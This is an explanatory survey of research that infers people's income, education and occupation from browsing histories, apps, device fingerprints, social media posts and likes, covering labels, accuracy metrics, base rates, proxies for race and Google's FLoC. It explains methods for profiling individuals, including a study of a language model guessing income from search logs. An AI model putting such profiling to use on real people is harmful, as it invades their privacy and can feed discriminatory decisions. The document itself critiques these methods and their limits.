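# Inferring socioeconomic status from online activity and résumés: methods, accuracy and fairness

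## What socioeconomic status is and how a guess about it is scored

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position in society, which researchers usually measure through income, wealth, education and occupation. Few people publish all these facts, but most leave a digital footprint of the sites they visit, the posts they write, the pages they like and the devices they use. Researchers and companies build statistical models that estimate status from these records, chat text and résumés. Social scientists want the estimates because income surveys are small and slow, and advertisers want them because income helps predict what a person can buy.

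Good scores for a research model show only that a model can infer status from a given kind of record. They don't show whether any system in use does so, or whether a decision about a person, such as a loan or a job interview, comes out differently as a result.

### Four measures that can disagree

Education, income and wealth can rank the same two people differently. A doctoral student has more education than a typical electrician, who enters the trade with a high school diploma and an apprenticeship, but the electrician earns about twice as much. The stipend for doctoral students on the federal Kirschstein awards is $29,364 in fiscal year 2026, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage for electricians at $63,190 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. Either person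 could be wealthier, since the electrician may own a house and the student may have rich parents or large debts.

Such mismatches are common. Ebeltoft, Eilertsen and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway*, took the four measures from government registers for more than 170,000 Norwegians aged 35 to 45. On a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, education and occupational prestige correlated at 0.58, income and wealth at 0.37, and education and income at 0.24. Faulty memory and exaggeration cannot explain the weak link between education and income, because the data did not come from questionnaires. Norwegian incomes are fairly equal, however, so the link may be stronger elsewhere. He and Tsvetkova (2023), in *A Method for Estimating Individual Socioeconomic Status of Twitter Users*, report a correlation of 0.455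 between income and education in a small American sample, which they still call surprisingly low.

Scholars disagree about whether to study income and education separately or as parts of a single status. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) reviewed 152 psychology articles and found 147 different procedures for measuring SES. About four in five articles gave no theoretical definition of it. The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In 2016, for example, higher-status Americans were more likely to vote for Donald Trump if status is measured by income, but for Hillary Clinton if it is measured by education. Antonoplis concludes that researchers should study income or education separately and stop treating them as measures of the same underlying quantity. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, the researchers He and Tsvetkova argue instead that status combines economic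 and cultural resources, so a good estimate of it need not match any single measure closely. In practice, this makes it hard to tell when an estimate is wrong, because no single measure is the right answer.

All of this concerns a person's present position, which is only loosely connected to their class background, the socioeconomic status of the family they grew up in. *Socioeconomic indicators in epidemiologic research* (d'Errico, Ricceri and colleagues, 2017) compared people with their fathers in eight European health cohorts. Father's occupational class correlated with the person's own education at between 0.20 and 0.39. Its correlation with the person's own occupational class was between 0.14 and 0.36 in seven cohorts and close to zero in the eighth, a group of women from the French national school system. A correct guess of a surgeon's income may therefore be very weak evidence of whether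 her parents were surgeons or cleaners.

### From traces to an estimate

Most of the models are built in the same way. *Computational Socioeconomics* (Gao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) attributes the method's appeal to cost, since phone records exist for almost everyone in a country, while household income is expensive to collect and may be available for only a few thousand families. Researchers therefore use the data from those families to estimate the income of the rest of the population.

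1. They collect traces and turn them into numbers, called features, such as how often a person posts or uses words on a given topic.
2. For a smaller group, they attach a ground-truth label to each person. This is the value that will count as correct, such as the income the person gave in a survey.
3. They fit a model, adjusting it until its predictions from the features come close to the labels.
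4. They test it on people whose labels it did not see during fitting, and if the results are good enough, apply it to everyone else.

Testing a model on people it was not trained on shows whether it has only memorized its training data. Levy Abitbol, Karsai and Fleury (2019), in *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*, described each user with 1,117 features, and one of their datasets held only 1,000 users. With more features than people, a model can fit the labels almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the status of new people. They held out a quarter of each dataset for testing. A common variant, cross-validation, repeats the training and testing with a different part held out each time.

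This protection is limited because the people in the test come from the same collection as the people in the training data. If everyone in it has a LinkedIn page, a good score is weak evidence of accuracy for people without one. Levy Abitbol and colleagues note that LinkedIn users tend to have more education and higher salaries than others.

### What a model learns from its label

The choice of label matters at least as much as the choice of model, because fitting rewards a model only for reproducing the label.

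Of the common labels, self-reported income is the closest to what most people mean by "income", but it is scarce and noisy. He and Tsvetkova started from a survey of 1,551 Americans, of whom 471 had shared their Twitter data, and ended with 182 whose income they could compare with an estimate. Ebeltoft and colleagues cite a repeatability of 0.46 for income in UK Biobank, a large British health study, against 0.78 for education. If random error explains all of the gap between 0.46 and 1, the output of a model that predicted everyone's true income exactly would still correlate at only about 0.68 (the square root of 0.46) with the incomes people reported. Some of a model's apparent error may therefore come from errors in the labels.

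Average pay for an occupation is much easier to obtain. *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues, 2015) searched Twitter profiles for job titles, removed about half the matches by hand (false matches such as "coal miner's daughter"), and assigned each of the remaining 5,191 users the mean British pay for their job group. There were 55 groups, so the "income" in this dataset takes at most 55 values. Every hairdresser is assigned £10,793, regardless of what they actually earn. A model trained on these labels learns to recognize occupations and rank them by pay. *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information* (2018) reused the same labels for 4,625 of the users, so it has the same limitation.

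Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues describe the variation in pay within their groups as small. Pay among American electricians gives some reason to doubt this, since the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $42,640 and the highest-paid tenth more than $108,510.

The average income of a neighborhood works in a similar way. Levy Abitbol and colleagues treated the place where a user tweeted most often as their home and assigned them the median income of the surrounding French census block, which typically has about 2,000 people. A student renting a room in a wealthy district is assigned the district's income. A model trained on this label learns where people live, or at least how people in richer and poorer places write. The same researchers also tried a less common label, ratings of homes that two architects made from satellite and street photographs. The architects agreed on 76% of homes, but Cohen's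 kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.169.

Some arithmetic shows how far a group average can flatter a model. Split each person's pay into the average for the occupation and the person's own distance from that average. If the model picks up nothing about the distance, then

r(prediction, own pay) = r(prediction, occupation average) × r(occupation average, own pay)

where r is the correlation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that occupation explains 40% of the variation in individual pay. The last term is then about 0.63, and a model that correlates at 0.63 with its labels correlates at only 0.40 with what people really earn. A real model might do better, since words that give away age or seniority also carry information about pay within an occupation. But nobody can tell without individual incomes to check against.

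He and Tsvetkova tested a method that places Twitter users on a status scale by the brands they follow, comparing its estimates with both job-title averages and individuals' own reports. Across 50 job titles, the typical estimate for people with a title correlated at 0.673 with the title's average salary. The correlation with self-reported income was only 0.188 among 182 people, and with education it was 0.269 among 200 people. The first figure is so much higher because averaging over hundreds of users per job cancels out individual differences. The survey test was also harder because it included people who followed only one brand, whereas the main sample required five. But when the survey sample was limited to people who followed at least three, the correlation with education rose to 0.344 while the one with income fell to 0.156, so the small number of brands followed is probably not the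 whole explanation for the weaker results.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. It means little without a baseline, the score of a trivial rule. In the census data of Levy Abitbol and colleagues, 54% of users fell into the lower of two income classes, so guessing "lower" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-status person above a randomly chosen low-status one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Levy Abitbol and colleagues reached 0.80 with occupational salaries as labels, 0.70 with neighborhood incomes and 0.61 with the architects' ratings. Each label came with a different set of users, so the differences in AUC are partly due to who was in the data.

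The correlation r measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in the true values that this line accounts for. An r of 0.63 gives an r² of 0.40, and an r of 0.2 gives an r² of only 0.04. Some studies, including He and Tsvetkova's, correlate ranks instead of amounts.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, whether the guesses are too high or too low. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues report £9,535 for their best model. A much weaker linear model, which used eight facts from the user's profile, had an r of only 0.205 and a mean absolute error of £11,460. The best model's correlation was three times as high, but its error was less than £2,000 smaller. Where surveys record income in brackets, the error is counted in brackets, so guessing the fifth for someone in the eighth is an error of three. Brackets are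 rarely equally wide, though. In the survey that He and Tsvetkova used, one near the bottom spans $10,000 and one near the top spans $100,000, but an error of one bracket counts the same in both places.

Macro-F1 suits estimates that sort people into categories. For each category, precision is the share of people the model put there who belong there, and recall is the share of its true members that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores, with every category weighted equally regardless of size. If 10% of a population has high incomes and a model never puts anyone in the high-income category, the model's accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for everyone else and 0 for the high earners, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

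### Why most people a good test flags can be the wrong people

Now suppose a better model for that population correctly classifies 80% of people with high incomes and 80% of people without. In a group of 1,000, it flags 80 of the 100 high earners and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 others. Of the 260 people flagged, 80 have high incomes, or about 31%.

The share of flags that are right (precision) depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of high earners in the population. Precision would be 80% at a base rate of 50%, but less than 4% at a base rate of 1%. Published tests often use classes of nearly equal size, as Levy Abitbol and colleagues did, and the precision measured in such a test does not apply to a search for a small group.

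The model's overall accuracy is 80%, which is also worse than the 90% it would get by flagging nobody. Its flags can still be useful, because a flagged person is three times as likely as the average person to have a high income. That could be enough for an advertiser who loses a fraction of a cent on each mistake. But seven in ten flags are wrong, which is a more serious problem when the decision matters to the person flagged.

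### Protected characteristics, proxies and disparate impact

Estimates of status raise legal questions partly because status is correlated with other attributes. A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using to discriminate in certain decisions. A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable and can take its place in a prediction or decision. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group more than others.

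Suppose a warehouse hires only people taller than 175 centimeters. The rule does not mention sex, but height is a proxy for it, and the rule excludes far more women than men. This is disparate impact even if the manager only wanted workers who could reach the top shelf. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on other factors, such as whether the job really requires that height.

The labels themselves can carry information about race. *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media* (2016) used the median household income in each user's ZIP code and took the proportion of white residents from the same census data. A model that learns to predict this income figure from a person's posts may also learn something about the area's racial makeup, even if its builders didn't intend it.

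## Estimating income and education from browsing histories and devices

Most models that estimate status from a browsing history give each website a weight and add up the weights of the sites a person visited. They use only information about who tends to visit each site and ignore its content. Other models use details of the device instead, such as its screen size, memory and graphics chip. Both kinds can predict income to some extent, but less well than they predict sex.

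### From a list of sites to a probability

1. Researchers reduce every address in the history to the site it belongs to and count the visits to each site. Many then keep only a yes or no for each one.
2. From people whose education or income they already know, they learn a weight for each site. If the aim is to predict degrees, the weight is positive for sites that attract people with degrees and negative for sites that attract people without.
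3. For a new person, they start from a number that reflects how common degrees are and add the weights of the sites the person visited.
4. They convert the sum to a probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of adults have a degree. Graduates are 1.5 times as likely as other adults to visit a certain newspaper's site and twice as likely to visit a certain crossword page. Statisticians call these two numbers likelihood ratios. Before we know anything about a person's browsing, the odds that she has a degree are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If she visits both sites, we multiply the odds by 1.5 and by 2 to get 1.29, which is a probability of 1.29/2.29, or about 56%.

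Models usually add instead of multiplying, because they work with logarithms. A site's weight is then the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

sum = −0.85 + 0.41 + 0.69 = 0.25

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.56

The calculation treats the two visits as independent evidence. Suppose that the crossword belongs to the newspaper and everyone reaches it through the front page. Her visit to the crossword then implies a visit to the front page, so the second visit adds no information. The odds should only double, to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. Counting some of the evidence twice has moved the model's answer from "probably no degree" to "probably a degree". The error grows with the number of overlapping sites. With ten sites that the same people always visit together, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the model would give 99.8%, while the right answer would still be 46%.

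Researchers can reduce this overconfidence by learning all the weights together, so that evidence shared by overlapping sites isn't counted repeatedly. Logistic regression, a standard method, does this by adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the labeled people as well as possible. Malmi and Weber (2016), in *You Are What Apps You Use*, applied it to the apps that 3,760 American Android users had opened during one month of 2015. They balanced their data so that half the people were in the higher income group. Among Fitbit users, 75% were in that group, so on its own the app would triple the odds of a higher income, but its learned weight of 0.58 multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Some of the difference probably comes from overlap with other apps. Some may also come from fitting the weights cautiously, which was necessary because there were 8,840 apps, more than twice the number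 of people.

LinkedIn had a weight of 0.45 and an app called Job Search had a weight of −0.43, so the two nearly cancelled out for a person who used both. Each weight is an adjustment to the rest of the sum, so it can mislead if read as a description of the app's users. For example, a note-taking app on LG phones had a weight of 0.37, although only 52% of its users were in the higher income group.

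### The Nielsen panel

*Who Does What on the Web* (Goel, Hofman and Sirer, 2012), the benchmark for site-weight models, studied about 250,000 Americans whose browsing was logged by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, between June 2009 and May 2010. The panel roughly matched the American online population. Members who shared a computer had to log in separately, which kept their histories apart. The typical member viewed 5,100 pages.

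The researchers recorded whether each person had visited each of the 100,000 most popular sites. Using the number of visits instead gave similar results. For household income, they pooled the sites that anyone in the household had visited. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate two groups by as wide a margin as possible. The sign of the sum determines a person's group. Its size shows how clear-cut the case is, but turning it into a probability takes another step.

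On people held out for testing, the model was right 70% of the time about college education, 68% of the time about whether household income was above $50,000, and 82% of the time about whether a person was white. It also placed 80% of people correctly above or below the age of 25, but 76% of the panel was above 25. AUC, which doesn't depend on how common each group is, was about 0.74 for education, 0.75 for income, 0.83 for race and 0.84 for sex. The income figure means that when the model compared a household above $50,000 with one below, it ranked the lower-income household higher about a quarter of the time.

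The test also put households with incomes of $55,000 and $500,000 in the same category, so the result does not show that browsing histories can distinguish comfortable households from rich ones.

When the researchers kept only the half of the panel with the most clear-cut sums, AUC for education and income rose to roughly 0.8. This approach can suit an advertiser who needs only some high-income households, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an estimate for every applicant, because the people it leaves out are the ones whose habits don't fit the pattern.

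Goel and colleagues note that advertising networks can reconstruct browsing histories by tracking people across sites. Their experiment shows what such a network could infer, but they did not examine whether any network was estimating income this way.

### Education, race and the sites people use

The same study compared how much people used news, health and reference sites. Adults with a postgraduate degree spent more than three times as much time on health sites as those with only some high school. Use also differed by race, with Asian users spending over 50% more time on news sites than any other group.

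Goel and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how much someone uses these three kinds of site from their age, education, sex, income, race and total internet use. With the other factors held constant, the differences by race largely disappeared, and education had the largest effect of any characteristic in the model.

The site-weight model nevertheless predicted race better than education. It used 100,000 separate sites, some with very lopsided audiences, whereas the regression covered only three broad categories. More than 90% of the visitors to Fox News were white, for instance, and grouping sites into categories discards this information. Malmi and Weber saw the same effect with apps. When they replaced the full list with counts in 48 app-store categories, their accuracy for sex fell from 82.3% to 74.6%. The detail that makes a browsing history useful for estimating education also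 helps a model predict race.

### Later tests with less data

Later American studies had fewer people or less data on each person, and their scores were lower. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) used a month of desktop or phone logs. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) used only 13 technical details that a browser reveals to websites, without any browsing history.

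| Study | Record | People | AUC for income | AUC for education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Sites visited in a year | about 250,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Kalimeri and colleagues | Sites or apps used in a month | 7,633 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Malmi and Weber | Apps used in a month | 3,760 | 0.645 | not tested |
| Berke and colleagues | 13 browser details | 8,400 | 0.52 to 0.62 | not tested |

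The studies used different cutoffs between higher and lower incomes, so small differences between their scores mean little. Scores also depend on the number of categories. The figures for Kalimeri and colleagues are for two classes. With eight income brackets and five levels of education, their model's average scores fell to 0.60 for income and 0.59 for education.

Wealth was easier to predict than income, both with six brackets (0.66) and with two classes (0.71). Age may explain this, since older people have had longer to save and age could be predicted fairly well from the logs.

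In Kalimeri and colleagues' sample, 63% of participants were in the college-graduate or postgraduate categories. In the census figures they cite, about 30% of American adults have a bachelor's degree or more, yet they describe the sample as close to the American population. Their education score therefore comes from a group with few people at the lower end of the education range.

They also dropped anyone who had visited fewer than 30 sites, because short histories gave unstable results. In a separate test that predicted sex, AUC rose from about 0.70 to 0.80 as the histories got longer. Such published scores describe people who use the web a good deal, and accuracy is probably worse for those who don't. But Malmi and Weber found that accuracy, averaged over all the characteristics they tested, rose with the number of apps a person had used up to about 100, then declined.

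### What the device gives away

A website can read a device's screen resolution, language settings, graphics chip and many other details through the browser. Each detail is common, but the combination is often rare enough to identify one device. Companies use this technique, called browser fingerprinting, to recognize people who have blocked or deleted their cookies. Berke and colleagues recruited 12,461 Americans through an online survey platform in December 2023 and asked each for permission to collect these details. The 8,400 who agreed had also reported their household income.

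The researchers trained a small neural network for each income bracket. With their settings, each network amounts to adding up weights, much like the site models. The AUC was 0.605 for households below $50,000 and 0.617 for those at $100,000 or more, but only 0.516 for the bracket in between, barely better than guessing. The researchers wanted to show that a simple model could find a signal, so a company with more data might do better.

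The most informative details for income were the graphics chip and its maker, the screen resolution, the user agent (the browser's description of itself and its operating system), and the memory. None was very informative on its own. Knowing the graphics chip removed 1.2% of the uncertainty about a person's income bracket, and knowing the memory removed 1.0%. By comparison, knowing the screen resolution removed 6% of the uncertainty about gender.

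A detail that predicts income only weakly overall can still be informative for a few people. Households with incomes below $50,000 made up 35% of the sample but more than 60% of those whose device reported 2 gigabytes of memory. That reading multiplies the odds of a low income by about 2.8, a larger factor than for either site in the invented example. Browser developers chose to round the memory reading to a power of two to protect privacy. The rounding makes individuals harder to single out, but it still sorts them into groups that differ in income.

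Berke and colleagues also found that the risk of being uniquely identified fell steadily as users' income rose. They repeatedly drew equal numbers of people from six income brackets, since members of a small group can look unusual merely because there are few of them. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that cheaper and older devices come in more varieties. Whatever the cause, a tracker can more easily recognize poorer users from one site to the next and assemble the browsing history that a site-weight model needs. This may expose them more than the device itself does, since the device is only a weak direct signal of income.

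Owning a particular device can be a stronger clue than the device's technical settings. *Coming Apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2023) measured how well people's purchases and habits reveal which group they belong to. In 2016 the brand that best predicted income was the iPhone, which Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, called "69 percent predictive". According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The still-coherent culture that is the United States* (2018), the task was to guess whether a person was in the top or the bottom quarter of incomes, so the figure is not the share of iPhone owners who were rich. The task left out the middle half of incomes, where guessing is hardest.

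Such clues also go out of date. In 1992, the brand most predictive of high income was Grey Poupon mustard. A model trained on web data from 2010 would need retraining today.

### Google's abandoned interest groups

A system can also group people by their browsing without trying to predict anything about them. In 2020 Google proposed FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts) to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. Google's Chrome browser would convert the sites a person had visited in the past seven days into a short code, using a method that tends to give similar histories the same code. A central server would then group the codes so that each group covered at least 2,000 people. Advertisers would see the number of a person's group but not the history behind it. Google tried the system on millions of Chrome users in 2021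 and canceled it in early 2022.

Critics had warned that the group number might reveal race or income. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on 2017 browsing histories that the measurement company comScore had collected from more than 90,000 devices in 50,000 American households. They first confirmed that browsing differed by race and income. Even on the ten most popular sites alone, every racial and income group's browsing differed from that of the whole population.

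They then checked how often a racial or income group was overrepresented in a FLoC group by more than 10 percentage points, the limit Google had used for sensitive subjects such as medical sites. For example, Black users made up 13% of the sample, so a FLoC group that was more than 23% Black would exceed the limit. Racial groups were overrepresented by this much no more often than if people had been assigned to FLoC groups at random, and the same was true of every income bracket.

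Berke and Calacci offer three explanations. The differences in browsing may have been too small to affect the groups. FLoC may have sorted people by interests that have little to do with race or income. Or it may have been bad at sorting people by interest. Their data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

The test also had limited power to detect a small effect. Each sample held only about 22,000 devices, so the researchers set the minimum group size at 30 instead of 2,000. The racial makeup of groups that small varies a lot by chance. If 13% of a population is Black, about 9% of random groups of 30 will be more than 23% Black.

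The result is compatible with the success of the Nielsen model. Goel and colleagues trained their model on people's incomes to find the sites that separated rich from poor. FLoC was not trained on incomes and grouped people by overall similarity, most of which may be unrelated to money.

FLoC was meant to prevent the tracking of individuals, but a person's group changed from week to week, and after four weeks the sequence of group numbers was unique for more than 95% of the samples. Trackers could have used the sequence to follow people across sites, rebuild their browsing histories and estimate their incomes from those.

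### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on site-weight models is still old, partly because the data is hard to get. Lut, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *How we browse* that earlier studies relied on company data that most academics cannot access. They paid participants $200 each for two weeks of browsing data and ended up with 31 people.

Some recent studies have suitable data but do not use it to estimate income or education. *Exposed* (2025) combines browsing logs with education levels for a representative American panel to study online tracking. *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) compares how well several kinds of model, including large language models, capture regular habits in browsing records.

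Results from phone networks are stronger. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a model that used Rwandan call records to predict individuals' socioeconomic status with a correlation of 0.68, based on features including how much people called, how they moved around and how much airtime they bought. The review cautions that such models need substantial adaptation before use in another country. *News or social media?* reports an even stronger relationship, with mobile service use explaining about 80% of the variation in status. However, that study used totals over many users, so its figure has the same weakness as the job-title averages for Twitter users.

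The most direct recent test, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), used Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available language model, to guess the education and monthly income of 212 Indians from their Google searches. The model's weighted F1, which resembles macro-F1 but gives larger categories more influence, was 0.73 for education (three levels) and 0.62 for income (four brackets). YouTube viewing histories gave lower scores of 0.67 and 0.51.

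These numbers are hard to judge because Zaman and Garimella give no baseline for education or income in this group. For sex, always guessing "man" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.74, because 174 of the 212 people were men. If most participants had degrees, a similar guess for education could come close to the model's 0.73.

The mistakes on income are easier to interpret. The model often placed high earners in the bracket from 20,000 to 50,000 rupees a month, because rich people also search for directions, entertainment and help with their children's schoolwork. It also overestimated the incomes of students and low earners who looked up expensive products, professional certificates or how to register a business.

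## Estimating income and occupation from social media posts, likes and connections

Facebook posts and likes predict a person's income about as accurately as age, sex, ethnicity, education, industry and ZIP code combined, but neither set of data predicts it very accurately. Studies of Twitter (now X) and the neighborhood network Nextdoor report much higher accuracy, but their models predict the average pay of an occupation or the typical income of an area, which is easier than predicting what one person earns.

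### How posts and likes become numbers

The simplest text feature is how often a person uses a word. Someone who writes "flight" 20 times in 10,000 words gets a value of 0.002 for it. But most words are rare, so a study of a few thousand people has too little data to learn a reliable weight for each one.

One solution is to group words that appear in similar contexts. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues sorted 71,555 common words into 200 clusters and measured how much each Twitter user used words from each cluster. "Comb", "curlers" and "eyebrows" fell into the same cluster, so a hairdresser who mentions combs but never curlers still resembles one who mentions curlers.

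Researchers record likes in a large table with a row for each person and a column for each page, entering a 1 if the person liked the page and a 0 otherwise. They compress the table with singular value decomposition, which finds columns that tend to go together and replaces them with a smaller number of scores. For example, if people who like one Las Vegas hotel tend to like others, a single score can stand for all the hotels. This step doesn't require income data, so researchers can calculate the scores from a large group of users, then use the few whose incomes they know to learn how much weight to give each score when predicting income.

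### Facebook users who reported their own incomes

For *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues recruited Americans through a paid survey panel in early 2015. Participants reported their total personal income for 2014 and let the researchers collect their page likes and status updates. The 2,623 people in the final sample averaged 822 likes and 18,377 words of status updates.

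The researchers compressed the likes to 300 scores and the words and short phrases to 700. They then fitted a ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores but keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The model predicted the logarithm of income, so the gap between $20,000 and $40,000 counted the same as the gap between $100,000 and $200,000. They tested the predictions on people whose data wasn't used to fit the model.

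Predictions from Facebook likes alone had a correlation of 0.27 with reported income, compared with 0.41 for posts alone and 0.43 for the two together. The best Facebook model therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in income (0.43²). Its typical error is only about 10% smaller than that of guessing the average for everyone (√(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.90). If the predictions and the logarithms of income follow bell curves, the model would pick the higher earner in a random pair about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

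Matz and colleagues also measured how well other facts about the participants predicted income, and how much Facebook data added to them.

| Other information | r without Facebook data | r with likes and posts added |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.43 |
| Age, sex and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Income of ZIP code | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Industry | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| All of the above | 0.42 | 0.48 |
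| All of the above and personality | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Posts and likes combined with the basic facts explain 23% of the variation, compared with about 36% if the two sources carried entirely separate information. Much of what Facebook data shows about income is therefore also in the basic facts. Likes alone added nothing to the full list. A company that already has a customer's education, industry and address would gain only a little from reading their posts, but could use the posts as a substitute if it had none of these facts.

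After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers found that higher earners wrote more about vacations, airports and things they were looking forward to. Lower earners more often used "I need", "idk", swear words and words for negative feelings such as "hate" and "bored".

Matz and colleagues consider the model accurate enough for targeted advertising but not for setting a starting salary. It can distinguish a very low income from a very high one, but not $70,000 from $75,000. They add that it would be cheaper for employers to ask applicants what salary they expect.

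### Twitter users and the pay of their occupations

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' best model predicted income for 5,191 Twitter users with a correlation of 0.633. This figure is not comparable with 0.43, because they assigned each user the average British pay for their job group, not what that person earned. The sample also included only people who named their job in their profile, who may tweet about work more than others do.

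The word clusters alone reached 0.608, and the most informative ones suggest that the model was largely recognizing jobs. One of the top ten contained "hair", "comb", "curlers" and "dye", and hairdressers were among the lowest-paid groups in the data. Another contained "prosecution", "indictment" and "defendant". The most informative cluster was about American politics, with words such as "republican", "gop" and "congressional". The researchers did not check where users lived, so they probably assigned British pay to some Americans.

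*Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information* predicted the occupational class of 4,625 of the same users, using nine classes that run from managers to elementary occupations such as cleaning. The best model was right 52% of the time, compared with 35% for putting everyone in the largest class, professionals. Most mistakes put people in a neighboring class.

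That study also predicted income from connections alone. It simulated random walks through the network, stepping from a user to an account they follow, then to another follower of that account, and so on. It then gave each user 32 numbers, chosen so that accounts often close together in the walks have similar numbers. These numbers predicted occupational pay with a correlation of 0.63, and adding the word clusters raised the correlation only to 0.64.

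Connections could therefore provide estimates for people who follow accounts but never post, although the study did not test this. Users in the original dataset had written about 2,080 tweets each on average, and people who never post may follow accounts for different reasons.

### How much the label mattered in France

Levy Abitbol and colleagues used the same features and algorithms with all three of their labels, but AUC ranged from 0.61 for the architects' ratings to 0.80 for the LinkedIn salaries. Replacing their best algorithm with the second best lowered AUC by at most 0.023, so the choice of dataset mattered roughly eight times as much as the choice between those two algorithms.

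It is unclear how much of this was due to the labels and how much to the different users in each group, a limitation Levy Abitbol, Fleury and Karsai (2019) acknowledge in *Optimal Proxy Selection for Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*. The LinkedIn group had 4,140 people, the neighborhood group 32,053 and the architects' group 1,000. Group size cannot explain the whole ranking, because the largest group came second. But people who link to their LinkedIn page from Twitter may be easier to classify. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to apply all three labels to the same people.

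### Learning from the audiences of websites

Individual incomes are hard to collect, but audience-measurement companies publish estimates of who visits a website. Culotta, Ravi and Cutler trained a model on these estimates in *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, and extended the work in *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data* (2016).

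1. They took audience estimates for 1,532 websites from the company Quantcast, such as the share of visitors with incomes above $150,000, and found Twitter accounts for 1,066 of the sites.
2. In the later version, they sampled 300 followers of each account and recorded which other accounts those people followed. Suppose the site Lifehacker has two followers. If both follow account C and one follows account D, then C gets a value of 1 and D a value of 0.5.
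3. They fitted a regression that predicts a site's audience from these values and from the words its followers use.

For sites not used to fit the model, the predicted and actual shares of visitors in each income band had correlations of 0.69 to 0.80. For three levels of education, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Economist* and *Forbes* were among the accounts most predictive of incomes above $150,000, while YouTube and PlayStation were among those most predictive of incomes below $50,000.

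These correlations describe whole audiences. To classify one person, the researchers added up the weights of the accounts that person followed, but they tested this only for sex, ethnicity and political preference. They explain that people rarely state their income or education on Twitter, so they had no labels to check against. The model's accuracy in predicting an individual's income is therefore unknown. Some of its income signal may also reflect age, since three of the five accounts most predictive of low income (PlayStation, IGN and Rockstar Games) were also among the five most predictive of being under 25.

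Culotta and colleagues found that using ten randomly chosen accounts that a person follows gave about 90% of the accuracy of using 200, but they showed this for personal traits such as sex and ethnicity, not for income.

### Placing people by the brands they follow

He and Tsvetkova did without labels altogether. They started with the Twitter followers of 341 American brands, including shops, restaurants, newspapers, sports organizations and television shows. Their method, correspondence analysis, looks for the strongest pattern in which brands have followers in common. For each user and brand, it calculates

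s = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share)

If the user follows the brand, the observed share is 1 divided by the total number of follows in the data; otherwise it is 0. The expected share is the user's share of all follows multiplied by the brand's share, so a popular brand or a user who follows everything does not distort the result. The method then places every user and brand along a line so that their positions reproduce the values of s as closely as possible.

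The calculation uses no information about money or education. He and Tsvetkova interpreted the line as status based on Bourdieu's theory of taste and class and on where the brands fell along it. Family Dollar and Dollar General were near one end, and SoulCycle, Peloton and *The New York Times* near the other. Brands with higher positions also tended to have a larger share of people with master's degrees in their Facebook audience (rank correlation 0.444).

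But the line is a poor guide to any one person's income or education, as the weak individual correlations reported earlier show. People follow brands they cannot afford, or follow them for discounts or out of curiosity. In the survey sample of about 195 people, positions on the line did not differ detectably by race. Income and education did not either, so the sample was probably too small to show whether the scale measures status and not race.

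### The Nextdoor study

Nextdoor checks new users' home addresses by mail and puts them in a forum with their neighbors, so researchers don't have to guess where people live. In *Lady and the Tramp Nextdoor*, Iqbal, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) collected 2.6 million posts from 64,283 neighborhoods in the US and 3,325 in the UK, written between November 2020 and September 2021. They used a language model to turn each post into 768 numbers, averaged these numbers for each neighborhood, and used the averages to predict the median income of its ZIP code or, in the UK, of a smaller census area.

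From text alone, the model explained 35% of the variation in income among American neighborhoods held out for testing and 59% among British ones. The British data had about 106 posts per neighborhood, compared with 34 in the American data, which may explain the gap. The paper's introduction gives 69% for text, but this matches the score on the British training data.

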